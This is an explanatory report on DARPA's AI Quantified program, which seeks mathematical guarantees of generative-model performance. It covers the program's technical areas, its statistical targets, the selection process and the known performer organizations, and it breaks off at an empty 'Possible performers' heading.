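# DARPA's AI Quantified Program: Goals, Technical Areas and Research Teams

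## What AI Quantified is and why DARPA started it

Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) is a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) that funds high-risk research. DARPA announced the program in May 2024. It focuses on generative AI, the software behind chatbots and image generators, and tests the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modeling, can guarantee what such a system can do and when it will or won't succeed. DARPA's formal call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), calls this "guaranteed quantification of AI capabilities".

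When it issued that call ("the solicitation"), DARPA held that nobody had a method for giving such guarantees. To find out whether a model could handle a task, people had to test it on a sample of similar tasks and hope the results would hold for the rest. AIQ funds one group of teams to derive mathematically how a model will perform and another to check those derivations on real models. The work covers three scales, from single problems to broad natural classes of problems.

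### How a DARPA program works

DARPA pays companies, universities, nonprofits and federal laboratories to do its research, and has no laboratories of its own. It calls these organizations performers. In fiscal year 2020, industry did 62 percent of DARPA's research by value and universities did 18 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021).

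DARPA gives its program managers an unusual amount of control. A manager, who typically comes from a university or a company, thinks up the program, sets its milestones in advance, chooses the research and can stop it if the idea is not working out. The DARPA director and the head of the manager's office have to agree, but the manager does not have to put proposals before a panel of peers, as a counterpart at the National Science Foundation must. DARPA's recruitment page *What is a Program Manager?* offers a two-year appointment that may be extended to four years. DARPA generally funds a project for three to five years, which the Congressional Research Service describes as just long enough to find out whether the idea is feasible. AIQ is planned to last 36 months, the shortest period in that range.

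DARPA expects many of its programs to fail, and tells job candidates that "failure is probable" in its fields. In 2011 its Falcon hypersonic vehicle exploded nine minutes into a 30-minute test flight, and its rocket-launch contest ended in 2020 without a winner. But DARPA-sponsored research also led to the internet and GPS. AIQ's existence is therefore evidence that a program manager thought the question was worth about three years of research, but it doesn't show that the answer is yes.

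That manager is Patrick Shafto, a professor of mathematics and computer science at Rutgers University. According to his DARPA biography, *Patrick Shafto*, he joined the agency in September 2023 after two years at the Institute for Advanced Study's School of Mathematics, and he studies the mathematics of how agents learn, a subject that borders on cognitive science. AIQ followed eight months after he joined. Shafto still ran the program in July 2026, according to *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) by Kitware, a software company that is one of the program's performers.

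The Information Innovation Office (I2O) issued the AIQ solicitation. On May 20, 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that the office was returning to an older name, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). AIQ is therefore now an IPTO program, although older pages still show I2O.

### Models, benchmarks and guarantees

Mathematically, a generative model is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. DARPA writes it as f_θ, where θ stands for all the parameters together. A large language model, which generates text, takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the parameters until these probabilities fit a very large body of existing text. Developers don't write in rules for tasks such as long division or reading a contract.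 The trained model's abilities are spread across billions of parameters, and nobody can identify them simply by reading the parameter values.

People therefore test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. HELM and BIG-bench are two large and influential ones. A model that answers 870 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 87 percent, but that score describes only those 1,000 questions, and users care about how the model will do on future ones. Researchers use the term "generalization" for how a model performs on inputs or tasks other than those in its training or its test.

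A guarantee is a proven statement that, under stated assumptions, performance will lie within stated limits, often with a stated probability. Statistics already provides a simple example. Suppose an examiner draws n questions independently and at random from a huge pool. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the sample score differs from the score on the whole pool by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For 1,000 questions and a margin of five percentage points (ε = 0.05), this upper bound is about 1.3 percent. The examiner who saw 87 percent can therefore be nearly 99 percent confident that the score on the whole pool is within five points of that figure.

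The inequality holds only for questions from the same pool. If someone rewords the questions, or gives the model a supply officer's actual email instead of an exam question, the guarantee no longer applies. Even when it does apply, it can be too loose to be useful. With only 100 questions, the same formula gives an upper limit of 1.21, and the examiner learns nothing because no probability exceeds 1. AIQ's hypothesis could fail in either of these ways, because real models do not meet the theorems' assumptions or because the limits are too wide to help anyone make a decision.

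### Quizzes made for people

DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), announced on May 29, compared generative AI with bridges, jets and rockets. Engineers can use mathematics to work out whether a bridge will stand before anyone drives over it. No equivalent mathematics exists for generative AI, which the armed forces still want to use. DARPA cited the Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI and the need to limit both the probability and the consequences of failure in partly or fully autonomous systems. It also named the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, as a partner.

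In the announcement, Shafto complains that current evaluation consists of "quizzes, like we would give to a person". Quizzes work for people because the examiner has a lifetime of knowledge about people. A student who can multiply 17 by 24 can almost certainly multiply 24 by 17, so one question can stand for many. Examiners lack that background with models, and DARPA warned that slightly rewording a question, or just changing the order of the words, may produce a completely different answer. Shafto concludes that evaluators need guarantees about generalization, and that these require mathematics. DARPA's *AIQ*, the program's permanent page, contains the same passage.

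The observation about rewording is empirical, and DARPA gave no figures for it. Rewording may well cause fewer failures in better models, though in August 2026 Kitware was still describing a "jagged edge of intelligence", meaning that a leading model can complete a very complex task and then fail at a seemingly simple one. The point about inference applies however good the models are. Even if a model had passed every rewording so far, an examiner would have no proof that it would pass the next one unless the examiner knew something about why it had passed the others.

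Testing is useful even without a mathematical proof, and people rely on many things that have only been tested. Doctors, for example, prescribe drugs based on trial results, without a theorem that derives a drug's effect from its chemistry. But a trial supports claims about patients like those who took part in it, and people keep using general-purpose models for tasks unlike any in the tests.

Shafto put the diagnosis more sharply in a July 2026 keynote, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, saying there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". The claim about prediction seems too strong. Shafto was speaking at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The workshop's organizers, in ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), acknowledged a substantial body of theory on generalization, on how far benchmark results can be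 predicted, and on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and amount of training. They made the narrower complaint, which is easier to defend, that this theory is often disconnected from the benchmarks people actually run and rarely influences their design.

### Two findings from 2023

DARPA supported its diagnosis in the solicitation with then-recent research. Language models had seemed to gain certain abilities suddenly as they grew, and people called these abilities emergent and thought them unpredictable. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) challenged that view, and DARPA cited the paper as evidence that the sudden jumps came from "improper scoring metrics".

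Suppose, for example, that a task asks for a ten-digit number, and an answer counts only if all ten digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰. As models get bigger and p gradually rises, the expected score goes from 0.1 percent at p = 0.5 to about 3 percent at 0.7, 35 percent at 0.9 and 90 percent at 0.99. The score stays near zero for a long time and then jumps. Giving credit for each correct digit would show steady progress instead.

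This supports the measurement half of AIQ's hypothesis better than the mathematical half, because a better choice of score removed the surprise, not a theorem about language models. But a person who needs the whole number can't use nine correct digits. For that person the leap is real, and predicting it requires knowing how p will grow. In 2024 DARPA wrote as though the question had an answer. Two years later, the organizers of the ICML workshop, several of whom take part in AIQ according to Kitware, still referred to "debates over emergent abilities" and cited them as a sign that the field cannot yet predict what its models will do.

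DARPA's other example was the leakage of training data. A language model can reproduce pieces of its training text, which matters if some of that text was private or secret. The solicitation cites Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), for the finding that outsiders could systematically extract such text with simple prompts, up to thousands of characters at a time. According to DARPA, the evidence suggested that larger models were more susceptible.

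That trend makes the case useful to DARPA's argument. Larger models scored higher on benchmarks while a hazard the benchmarks didn't measure grew, so a good score did not rule out that hazard. Still, the researchers found the leak by testing models. DARPA cited it as an example of how the lack of theory hinders safe operation, but did not explain how a theory would have caught the problem sooner. The finding also describes the models of 2023 and does not by itself show how readily current ones leak.

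### Timeline

The application dates below come from the solicitation as DARPA posted it on June 4, 2024. The date for the evaluation contract is when Kitware announced it publicly, in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), not when it was awarded.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Shafto joins DARPA |
| May 29, 2024 | DARPA announces AIQ |
| June 4, 2024 | DARPA posts the solicitation |
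| June 14, 2024 | Date of the Proposers Day, a briefing for prospective applicants |
| June 25, 2024 | Deadline for two-page abstracts |
| August 13, 2024 | Deadline for full proposals |
| January 15, 2025 | Start date that DARPA told applicants to assume in their budgets |
| December 18, 2025 | Kitware announces a $3.7 million contract to test the program's theories |
| May 20, 2026 | DARPA renames I2O as IPTO |
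| July 10, 2026 | ICML workshop in Seoul, with Shafto's keynote on AIQ |
| August 31, 2026 | Kitware publishes its account of the workshop |

The keynote, Kitware reported, included recent work that uses AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

DARPA planned AIQ as two phases of 18 months each. If the work had started in January 2025, the first phase would have ended in July 2026 and the second in January 2028. It seems to have started around the middle of 2025 instead, because Shafto promised in the July 2026 keynote to take stock "after one year". That would move the finish to around the middle of 2028. Shafto's four-year appointment began in September 2023 and runs out in September 2027, so someone else may be in charge during the final evaluation.

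## What the teams must predict, and how closely

AIQ's theorists, whom DARPA groups under Technical Area 1 (TA1), must use a model's test results to predict how it will perform in situations that nobody has tested. DARPA set this task at three scales, which it calls capability levels. *DARPA schedules AIQ Proposers Day*, in which IC News relayed the agency's notice for the June 2024 briefing, gives the shortest definitions. The specific problem level concerns individual inputs and their outputs, and the class level concerns collections of inputs and outputs. At the natural class level, teams study which inputs a model will handle well because of its architecture (the design of its network) or its training data.

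| Capability level | What the team starts from | What it must predict | What counts as success | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | Results on part of a test | Results on the rest of the test | A prediction within 5% of the test value | 1 |
| Classes of problems | Results on some tasks | Responses across a region of related tasks | Correct prediction of responses "(and brevity)" | 1, with compositions of classes in 2 |
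| Natural classes | A class of tasks and several models | Which model will do best | Choosing the best model | 2 |

### Specific problems

For single problems, DARPA suggests a method called leave-k-out cross-validation. Suppose a model has answered all 2,000 questions in a benchmark. An evaluator hides the results for k of them, say 1,000, and gives the team the other 1,000 results. The team predicts the hidden results, the evaluator compares the predictions with the real ones, and they repeat this with a different set of results hidden. Where possible, the questions should come from existing benchmarks, so that people can compare the new methods with the old ones.

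The prediction should be "within 5% of the test value". This target makes little sense for a single question marked right or wrong. If a theory gives the model a 70 percent chance of answering correctly, the prediction will be 30 points off when the model succeeds and 70 points off when it fails, even if 70 percent is the right probability. The target works much better for an average over many questions or a task with a graded score.

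For an average, though, the target can be too easy. If the evaluator picks the 1,000 hidden questions at random, a team can predict that the model will score the same on them as on the 1,000 visible questions. For a model that is right about 70 percent of the time, the two scores will differ by less than five percentage points in more than 98 percent of such splits. This works because the two sets of questions are alike, so the team needs no theory of language models.

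The difficulty therefore depends on how the evaluator chooses the hidden questions. DARPA describes this level as generalizing to "the neighborhood around a point", which suggests questions similar but not identical to the known ones, such as rewordings. Simple averaging could give very inaccurate predictions for these questions if the model is as sensitive to wording as DARPA feared. The solicitation leaves the choice of questions open, but it requires the evaluators to compare AIQ's methods with the best existing ones, and a theory that only matched simple averaging would show no improvement.

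### How many questions a 5 percent target needs

The test value is itself an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set, and recommends that evaluators report a standard error next to each score. If a model would answer a fraction p of the larger set correctly, the standard error of its score on n independent questions is √(p(1−p)/n). About 95 percent of such tests give a score within 1.96 standard errors of p.

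If a model's true accuracy is 70 percent, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points, so it will usually land within about nine points of 70. On 1,000 questions, the range shrinks to about ±2.8 points. Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every possible accuracy, gives a wider range of ±4.3 points for the same 1,000 questions.

Suppose a team has a perfect theory and predicts exactly 70 percent. With 100 questions, the perfect theory will still fail about 23 percent of the time because the score will fall outside the band from 65 to 75. Another team, with a poor theory, predicts 62 percent, which is eight points too low, but its theory will pass 29 percent of the time. With so few questions, it is hard to tell the two theories apart. With 1,000 questions, the perfect theory fails about once in 2,000 tests, and the poor one passes about 2 percent of the time.

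These figures are based on reading "within 5%" as five percentage points. Read literally, it means 5 percent of the test value, a relative error that comes to 3.5 points for a score of 70. The solicitation's prose does not make clear which is meant. If the error is relative, the perfect theory would fail nearly 45 percent of the 100-question tests. The table below gives the number of independent questions needed for a perfect prediction to pass about 95 percent of the time.

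| True accuracy | Questions needed for ±5 points | 5% of the accuracy, in points | Questions needed for that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 246 | 1.0 | 6,147 |
| 50% | 385 | 2.5 | 1,537 |
| 70% | 323 | 3.5 | 659 |
| 90% | 139 | 4.5 | 171 |

The two readings nearly agree for strong models but differ widely for weak ones. At 20 percent accuracy, the relative target needs 25 times as many questions as the absolute target. Both targets are loose for a very strong model. If a team predicts 98 percent and the model scores 94, the prediction meets both targets, although the model made three times as many errors as the team expected.

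Real tests may need more questions than this, because questions are often not independent. A benchmark may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage can miss all ten. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for analyzing model tests, reports that standard errors that account for such grouping can be more than three times the usual ones. At three times, the range for 1,000 questions grows from about ±3 points to about ±8.5, and an evaluator would need nine times as many questions to bring it back to about ±3. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same question vary from run to run. The paper reports that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

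### Classes of problems

At the second level, a team has to make predictions about a whole class of tasks. DARPA defines each class by the language ability a task needs, the type of problem and the subject area. For example, one class could contain the endless possible questions that require reading English, solving a ratio problem and knowing about fuel supplies. A team would see how a model did on some of these questions and predict its responses to others.

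The scoring is less definite here than for specific problems. The solicitation refers to "correct prediction of responses (and brevity)" without a numerical threshold in the text. Predicting a response could mean predicting what the model will write, or only whether its answer will be right. DARPA did not explain "brevity", which might refer to the length of the model's answers or to a preference for short descriptions of a class.

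A central difficulty at this level is knowing when the tested tasks cover enough of the region. *Certifiable Evaluation*, a paper with no known link to AIQ, works this out for a simple model of test scores. It represents an AI model's capabilities and a task's demands as two lists of r numbers. The expected score is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the observed score adds random noise. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that a benchmark with fewer than r tasks cannot support any useful guarantee about tasks outside it.

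For example, when r = 2, a model might have a reading ability a and an arithmetic ability b. If a benchmark has only one task, which tests pure reading, and the model scores 0.6, then a = 0.6 but b is unknown, so the score on an arithmetic task could be anything. If a second task demands both abilities equally and the model scores a + b = 0.9, then b = 0.3. These two values are enough to calculate the expected score on any other mixture of the two abilities.

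The tasks also have to differ enough. Suppose the second task gives reading a weight of 1 and arithmetic a weight of only 0.1. Its expected score is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.63. If noise raises that to 0.64, the estimate of b jumps from 0.3 to 0.4, so an error of one point in the score becomes an error of ten points in b. The paper's prediction intervals likewise widen as the benchmark's tasks become more alike. A thousand questions on nearly the same thing may give a very precise average for that thing but hardly any information about the rest of the class. The proof also depends on how well two or twenty numbers describe a real language model, which is an empirical question.

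In the second phase, DARPA wanted predictions for compositions of classes, which are tasks that need several abilities at once. Suppose a model translates 90 percent of supply requests correctly and does the arithmetic correctly in 80 percent of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, it gets both steps right 72 percent of the time. If they are related, the figure can be anywhere from 70 percent, when the errors never fall on the same request, to 80 percent, when every translation error falls on a request where the arithmetic is also wrong. With five steps at 90 percent each, the range is 50 to 90 percent. A team therefore needs to know how errors on the different steps are related. These calculations also assume that the model does each step as well in combination as it does alone.

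### Natural classes

At the third level, a team gets a class of tasks and must choose the model that will do best on them, which DARPA calls the inverse problem. DARPA's example is whether Llama, a family of language models from Meta, or Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, would perform better on logical reasoning.

A team can easily pick the better of two models by chance. A coin toss would be right half the time, and five tosses in a row would all be right about 3 percent of the time, so a team would have to choose correctly for many classes before its success meant much. Models with similar accuracy are also hard to rank. If one model's true accuracy is 71 percent and the other's is 70, an evaluator would need about 16,000 independent questions for each model to reduce the margin of error on the difference to one point. Giving both models the same questions helps if they tend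 to miss the same ones. A wrong choice between two such models matters very little to the user, though.

A team that succeeds at the first level can still rank models incorrectly. If two models' real scores are less than ten points apart, predictions within five points of each score can put the models in the wrong order.

Beyond picking the better model, DARPA has the more ambitious aim of learning which architectural choices suit a given application. Its solicitation mentions mathematical approaches that could reveal something about a model's behavior before it is trained, which would be valuable because training is expensive. But the Llama and Phi-2 example is a poor test of such approaches. Both models are transformers, the standard network design for language models, and they differ in size and training data as well as design details. A team could choose correctly between them because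 it knew what Microsoft had trained Phi-2 on, without learning anything about architecture. To isolate the effect of architecture, somebody would have to train different designs on the same data.

### Averages and worst cases

Even a very close prediction of a score is weaker than the guarantee many users would want. Suppose a team predicts that a model will process 95 percent of supply requests correctly, and a test on 10,000 requests confirms it. The model still got about 500 requests wrong, and the prediction does not identify them. The errors may be scattered at random, or the model may fail on every request with the day written before the month, if those make up 5 percent of the test. In that case, a unit in Europe, where 40 percent of requests might use that format, would see an accuracy of 60 percent.

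A worst-case bound applies to each input separately. For example, it could state that the model's probability of failure is at most 5 percent for every request in a defined set. The average failure rate is then also at most 5 percent for any mixture of requests from that set, including the European one. An average failure rate of 5 percent doesn't guarantee that every request stays within that limit. At most 10 percent of the requests in the tested mixture can have a failure probability of 50 percent or more, but a user can't tell from the average which ones to avoid.

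Testing cannot establish a worst-case bound for a large set of inputs. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without an error, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its average failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, but it may still always get particular questions wrong. A worst-case bound has to be proved from facts about the model. Such bounds are usually loose, because a proof that covers every input has to allow for the worst of them.

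Predicting individual successes and failures lies between the two. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for this ability, uses the results of dozens of language models on 11,383 questions from one existing benchmark and 5,761 from another. Separate programs, called assessors, learn from some of the results on the first benchmark and try to predict the rest, question by question. They then try to predict the results on the whole second benchmark, which is unfamiliar material. The paper lists DARPA's program among the research agendas whose methods PredictaBoard could test.

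Predicting a model's average accuracy is a different problem from predicting which questions it will get wrong. On 11,383 independent questions, the sampling range for a model with 70 percent accuracy is less than one percentage point either way, so an evaluator could check a prediction of the average very precisely. But the model would get more than 3,400 questions wrong, and even a perfect prediction of the average would not identify which ones.

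AIQ asks its theorists for proofs as well as accurate numbers. In December 2025 Kitware described the theorists' product as predictions with formal guarantees and "verifiable performance bounds". The 5 percent target measures only accuracy, and a curve fitted to old results, with no theorem behind it, could also come within 5 percent of a test value. Somebody has to examine the proof separately to find out what it guarantees.

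### Theorists and evaluators

DARPA assigned a second group, Technical Area 2 (TA2), to check the TA1 teams' theories. No organization may work in both areas, even as a subcontractor, so a TA1 team can't run the program's official test of its own theory. TA1 teams must still support their mathematics with tests on datasets they choose, and write software that demonstrates the results, before TA2 tests those results at a larger scale.

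Along with a theorem, a TA1 team must provide a plan that includes the software, a delivery schedule, and the tests and datasets it wants TA2 to use. The plan must also list any special requirements, such as a particular way of sampling questions, and the main assumptions behind the predicted accuracy. An evaluator who didn't know these assumptions could easily run an irrelevant test. For example, a theorem that assumes independent questions doesn't cover a test that asks ten questions about one passage.

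In return, TA2 defines the software interfaces that all the theories must fit. It reruns the TA1 results on large datasets, records where models do and don't generalize, and builds baselines for comparison where none exist. TA2 and a government team design the tests together. For TA2, Kitware is building an open-source toolkit called MAGNET. The abstract of *MAGNET*, the paper that introduced the toolkit, distinguishes this work from ordinary benchmarking, which measures what a model can do. AIQ's evaluators test whether a theoretical guarantee holds in experiments when its assumptions are met. A theory could therefore do well by correctly predicting that a model will score badly.

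In August 2026, Kitware drew the relationship as a loop, with experimental results going back to the theorists. The solicitation also required the two sides to plan for close collaboration and sign agreements that let them exchange information. This helps a team repair a theory that has failed. But if a team keeps adjusting its theory after seeing the results on a set of questions, the evaluators need new questions for the final test. Otherwise, they will be measuring how well the team has fitted its theory to the old ones.

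### The models named for testing

DARPA called for teams to evaluate their methods on open-source models "such as Llama" and at least one other model from a short list, to show that the methods were not tied to a single model. The list includes Phi-2, ViT, Llava, Kosmos-2 and Stable Diffusion. Llava and Kosmos-2 handle both images and text. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. ViT, from Google, is an unusual choice for a program about generative AI because people mainly use it to classify images.

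DARPA chose the list to cover different kinds of data, developers and designs. The rule requires much less variety, since a team could satisfy it with Llama and Phi-2, which are both language transformers. Kitware's later descriptions refer specifically to theories about transformer models, so diffusion models may have become a smaller part of the program than the list suggests.

Researchers can download and inspect the parameters of all these models, but AIQ is eventually meant for models they can't inspect. DARPA's contract notice, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024), gives the goal as assessing capabilities "without access to internals", the position of anyone who uses a company's model over the internet. DARPA expected open models to speed up this work because their architectures resemble those of proprietary models. A team can look inside an open model while developing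 a method, then test whether the method works without that access.

For the program's own tests, the evaluators were to "close" the open models by finetuning them, or training them further on additional data. The solicitation does not describe the procedure. Presumably the evaluators would keep the new parameters to themselves, so that a team could no longer download the exact model under test or look up its published scores. The team would still know the model's architecture, which finetuning would not change, and which public model the evaluators had started from, while people who buy access to a proprietary model may know neither.

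### Phases and later changes

Each of AIQ's two 18-month phases ends with an evaluation. Phase 1 covers specific problems and classes of problems, and Phase 2 covers compositions of classes and the choice of architecture. The teams meet about every six months in Phase 1 and twice in Phase 2, and they call the government team monthly in both phases.

DARPA set out the metrics for the phases in a chart, and the 5 percent figure is the only numerical target in the solicitation's prose. DARPA wrote that TA1's metrics would emphasize mathematical precision about whether generalization is possible and where its limits lie, while TA2's would emphasize empirical precision. It expected both groups to produce results for more than one model. Because TA1's metrics cover limits, a proof that no test of a certain kind can predict a certain ability would also count as progress.

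The amendments mostly changed the application process. The first, issued on the same day as DARPA's original text, added rules for reviewing abstracts but did not change the technical requirements. Grantexec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a summary of the fourth amendment, shows that DARPA extended the deadline for abstracts by three days and the deadline for full proposals by a week, to August 20, 2024. It describes the same capability levels, technical areas and phases as before. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a page that tracks the contract notice, lists July 19 as the date of the last update before the deadline.

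SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records a contract award to the research institute SRI International dated May 15, 2025, which supports the mid-2025 start that Shafto's keynote implied. If SRI's first phase began then and ran for the planned 18 months, it ended in mid-November 2026. Other teams may have started on other dates, but DARPA planned to align their schedules where necessary, so the first program-wide evaluation probably falls around the end of 2026.

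## How teams were chosen and which are known

DARPA opened the competition for AIQ in June 2024, and the earliest contracts on public record began in May 2025. The agency published detailed selection rules, but its program page does not list the winners. Identifying the teams means piecing together contract records, company and university announcements, and acknowledgments in research papers.

### From abstract to award

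Every applicant first had to write a two-page abstract, and the original timetable allowed three weeks for it. DARPA wanted the abstract to present an innovative idea, show an accurate grasp of the science, explain the technical difficulties and include "clear calculations" in support. It gave the most weight to the idea, then to the applicant's demonstrated ability to explore it rigorously, and then to whether the amount of work proposed was in proportion to the idea.

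DARPA answered each abstract in writing, with reasons, and either encouraged or discouraged a full proposal. Applicants it discouraged could go no further, so DARPA could turn down a promising theorem after reading two pages about it. The early decision also spared those applicants the work of preparing a full proposal, which needed a technical and management volume, a cost volume, a detailed cost spreadsheet and a summary slide.

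DARPA listed three criteria for full proposals in order of importance, without numerical weights. The first was scientific and technical merit. The approach had to be new but feasible, the team needed the right expertise, and the proposal had to identify the main risks and explain how the team would reduce them. The second was relevance to DARPA's mission, including the team's ability to get its results into use in research, industry or the armed forces. The third was cost realism, meaning whether the budget matched the work.

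A low price gave applicants little advantage. DARPA warned that too much emphasis on cost could tempt them to propose safe ideas with junior staff, and it discouraged them from doing so. For example, a low budget that paid for only one graduate student to prove a very hard theorem would have been unrealistic.

Reviewers judged each proposal on its own merits and did not compare it with the others. DARPA called a proposal "selectable" if its strengths were good enough, but warned that some selectable proposals might not be funded because money was limited. The solicitation gives no formula for choosing among selectable proposals and refers only to the agency's "technical, policy, and programmatic goals". If several of them relied on scaling laws, for example, DARPA could fund the best one or two and spend the rest of the money on different kinds of mathematics. DARPA program managers have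 considerable freedom, and it probably matters most at this stage. DARPA has not explained how it made this choice for AIQ.

The only clue to the number of applicants is HigherGov's *HR001125CE017* (2025), a page that tracks Kitware's contract and lists 13 bids. The record doesn't show whether these were all proposals for TA2, in which case Kitware beat 12 others, or full proposals for the whole program. In the second case, applicants who got past the abstract stage had good odds, since at least five organizations have people with AIQ funding.

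After the scientific review, when DARPA chose a team for a grant or a cooperative agreement to do fundamental research, it also assessed the team's senior and key people for possible undue foreign influence. (A cooperative agreement is like a grant, but the agency is more involved in the work.) The purpose was to protect critical technology and the researchers' intellectual property. DARPA kept this assessment separate from the scientific review and had to complete it before making the final award, so a team could pass the scientific review and still not be funded. The solicitation doesn't detail what counts as a risk, which is covered in separate instructions. Its description of the assessment covers grants and cooperative agreements, which universities commonly receive, but doesn't mention contracts like Kitware's.

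Foreign organizations could apply if they complied with export controls and security rules. DARPA encouraged small businesses, historically Black colleges and other minority institutions to take part but reserved no awards for them. Federally funded research centers and government bodies had to ask about their eligibility before sending an abstract.

### Why no organization may do both jobs

An organization could apply in both areas but win in only one, because DARPA barred organizations from working in both. The rule keeps theorists from running the official tests of their own theories, and it also protects them from their rivals. An evaluator with its own theory in the program would see its rivals' software and assumptions early and then help decide how to test them. Even an honest evaluator might find it hard to choose between two reasonable tests if one favored its own approach.

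The rule applies to whole organizations, which makes it easy to enforce but rather blunt. A university with one statistician on a TA1 theory team can't supply a psychologist to a TA2 evaluation team, even if the two have never met. This could exclude useful people, because DARPA wanted different expertise for each job and a large university has both kinds. DARPA expected people with deep knowledge of a field such as mathematics, theoretical computer science or statistics to lead the TA1 teams. For TA2, it wanted computational, cognitive or behavioral scientists with experience of evaluating AI.

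The rule doesn't stop people on the two sides from working together, and DARPA didn't want it to. Brian Hu of Kitware and Guido Montúfar, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who has AIQ funding, helped to organize the same ICML workshop in July 2026. The rule also can't remove the two sides' shared interest in making the program look worth continuing, since DARPA pays both the theorists and the evaluators from it. The government team that works with TA2 on the tests is a partial check on that interest, although it is also part of the program.

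Subcontracting is the most likely way for an organization to end up on both sides unnoticed. As of May 2025, HigherGov listed no subcontracts under Kitware's award.

### Unclassified, publishable and mostly open

DARPA accepted only unclassified proposals and expected the work to stay unclassified. It also expected applicants to meet the program's goals through fundamental research, which the solicitation defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It did not plan any restrictions on publishing such work.

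DARPA expected this but did not promise it, and it could also choose a proposal that did not count as fundamental research. It would then either work with the applicant to change the project until it qualified or require the applicant to accept restrictions. Applicants said whether they considered their work fundamental, but DARPA made the final decision. Different parts of one project could have different rules. For example, a company might do restricted work while a university under the same award published freely.

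DARPA "highly encouraged" applicants to choose open-source terms for software, such as the Apache and MIT licenses, but did not require it. These licenses let anybody use, change and share the code, including in commercial products. DARPA wanted the code in public repositories such as GitHub, where the government team, other teams in the program and outside researchers could examine it. Reviewers considered how an applicant's intellectual property claims would affect the government's ability to use the results, so a team that wanted to keep its code closed may have hurt its chances.

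Openness matters more in AIQ than in many defense programs because the program's product is a guarantee. If the proofs and code are published, other mathematicians can look for gaps in the proofs, and other evaluators can rerun the code on new models. A user who can't see either has to take the guarantee on trust, which is roughly the problem AIQ is supposed to solve.

The policy also helps identify participants, because scientists who publish normally acknowledge their funders, often with an award number. Several of AIQ's participants are publicly known only from these acknowledgments.

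### The known performers

Five organizations have a documented connection with AIQ. "Not given" in the table means that the listed evidence does not include the item.

| Organization | Researcher named | Technical area | Award number | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitware | Not given | TA2 | HR001125CE017 | Up to $3,715,656 | Contract record and company announcement |
| SRI International | Not given | Not given | HR001125CE020 | $1,768,725 | Award notice |
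| Harvard University | Cengiz Pehlevan | Not given, probably TA1 | HR00112520041 | Not given | Acknowledgment in a paper |
| UCLA | Guido Montúfar | Not given, probably TA1 | HR00112520014 | Not given | Acknowledgment in a paper |
| Stanford University | Percy Liang | Not given | Not given | Not given | Acknowledgment in a paper |

In the award numbers, HR0011 identifies DARPA's contracting office and 25 is the fiscal year. The next character in the first two numbers is a C, for contract. In the Harvard and UCLA numbers it is a 2, which normally indicates a cooperative agreement. If those two awards are cooperative agreements, DARPA's foreign-influence review would have applied to them.

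The evidence is strongest for Kitware, because the company's account and the government's record agree on the contract number and amount. The evidence for SRI, a nonprofit research institute in California, is equally official, but the notice reproduced by SAM Daily ties the money to AIQ without describing the research. SRI may well be a TA1 team, since Kitware describes itself as leading the program's testing. But SRI could also be working on the testing, so its role remains uncertain.

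An acknowledgment is weaker evidence than a contract record. It shows that a researcher has received money from the program, but the researcher may be a partner on another institution's award. A paper that acknowledges AIQ funding is also not necessarily a product of AIQ, as the Harvard case shows. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) credits Pehlevan's funding to two DARPA grants, one of them labeled AIQ, and to the National Science Foundation, the Simons Foundation's collaboration on the physics of learning and a Harvard fund. The paper first appeared in March 2025, two months before the earliest known AIQ contracts began, so either Harvard's award started sooner or the acknowledgment was added in a later version. Its subject is also somewhat removed from AIQ's main target, because recurrent networks are an older design than the transformers used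 in today's language models.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) lists "DARPA AIQ project HR00112520014" and German research funds among the sources of support for Montúfar, who is at UCLA. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. The paper studies what happens when the steps are so large that the process can become chaotic. This research may help explain what a network learns, but it doesn't directly predict a test score.

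The Stanford paper, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), is much closer to the question AIQ addresses. It forecasts a large model's benchmark performance from the results of small models given hints, such as part of a worked solution. AIQ supported Liang, one of the nine authors, according to the acknowledgments. The forecasts come from curves fitted to data, without proof, so they don't show whether Liang works for TA1 or TA2. He is well known for work on evaluation, including HELM, and could plausibly belong to either.

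Another author of that paper, Tatsunori Hashimoto, has DARPA agreement HR00112520013. Its number comes immediately before Montúfar's, but the acknowledgment doesn't label it as AIQ. The consecutive numbers suggest that DARPA's contracting staff handled the agreements at about the same time. The agreements could still belong to different programs, because DARPA numbers awards from many programs in the same series.

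### Possible performers

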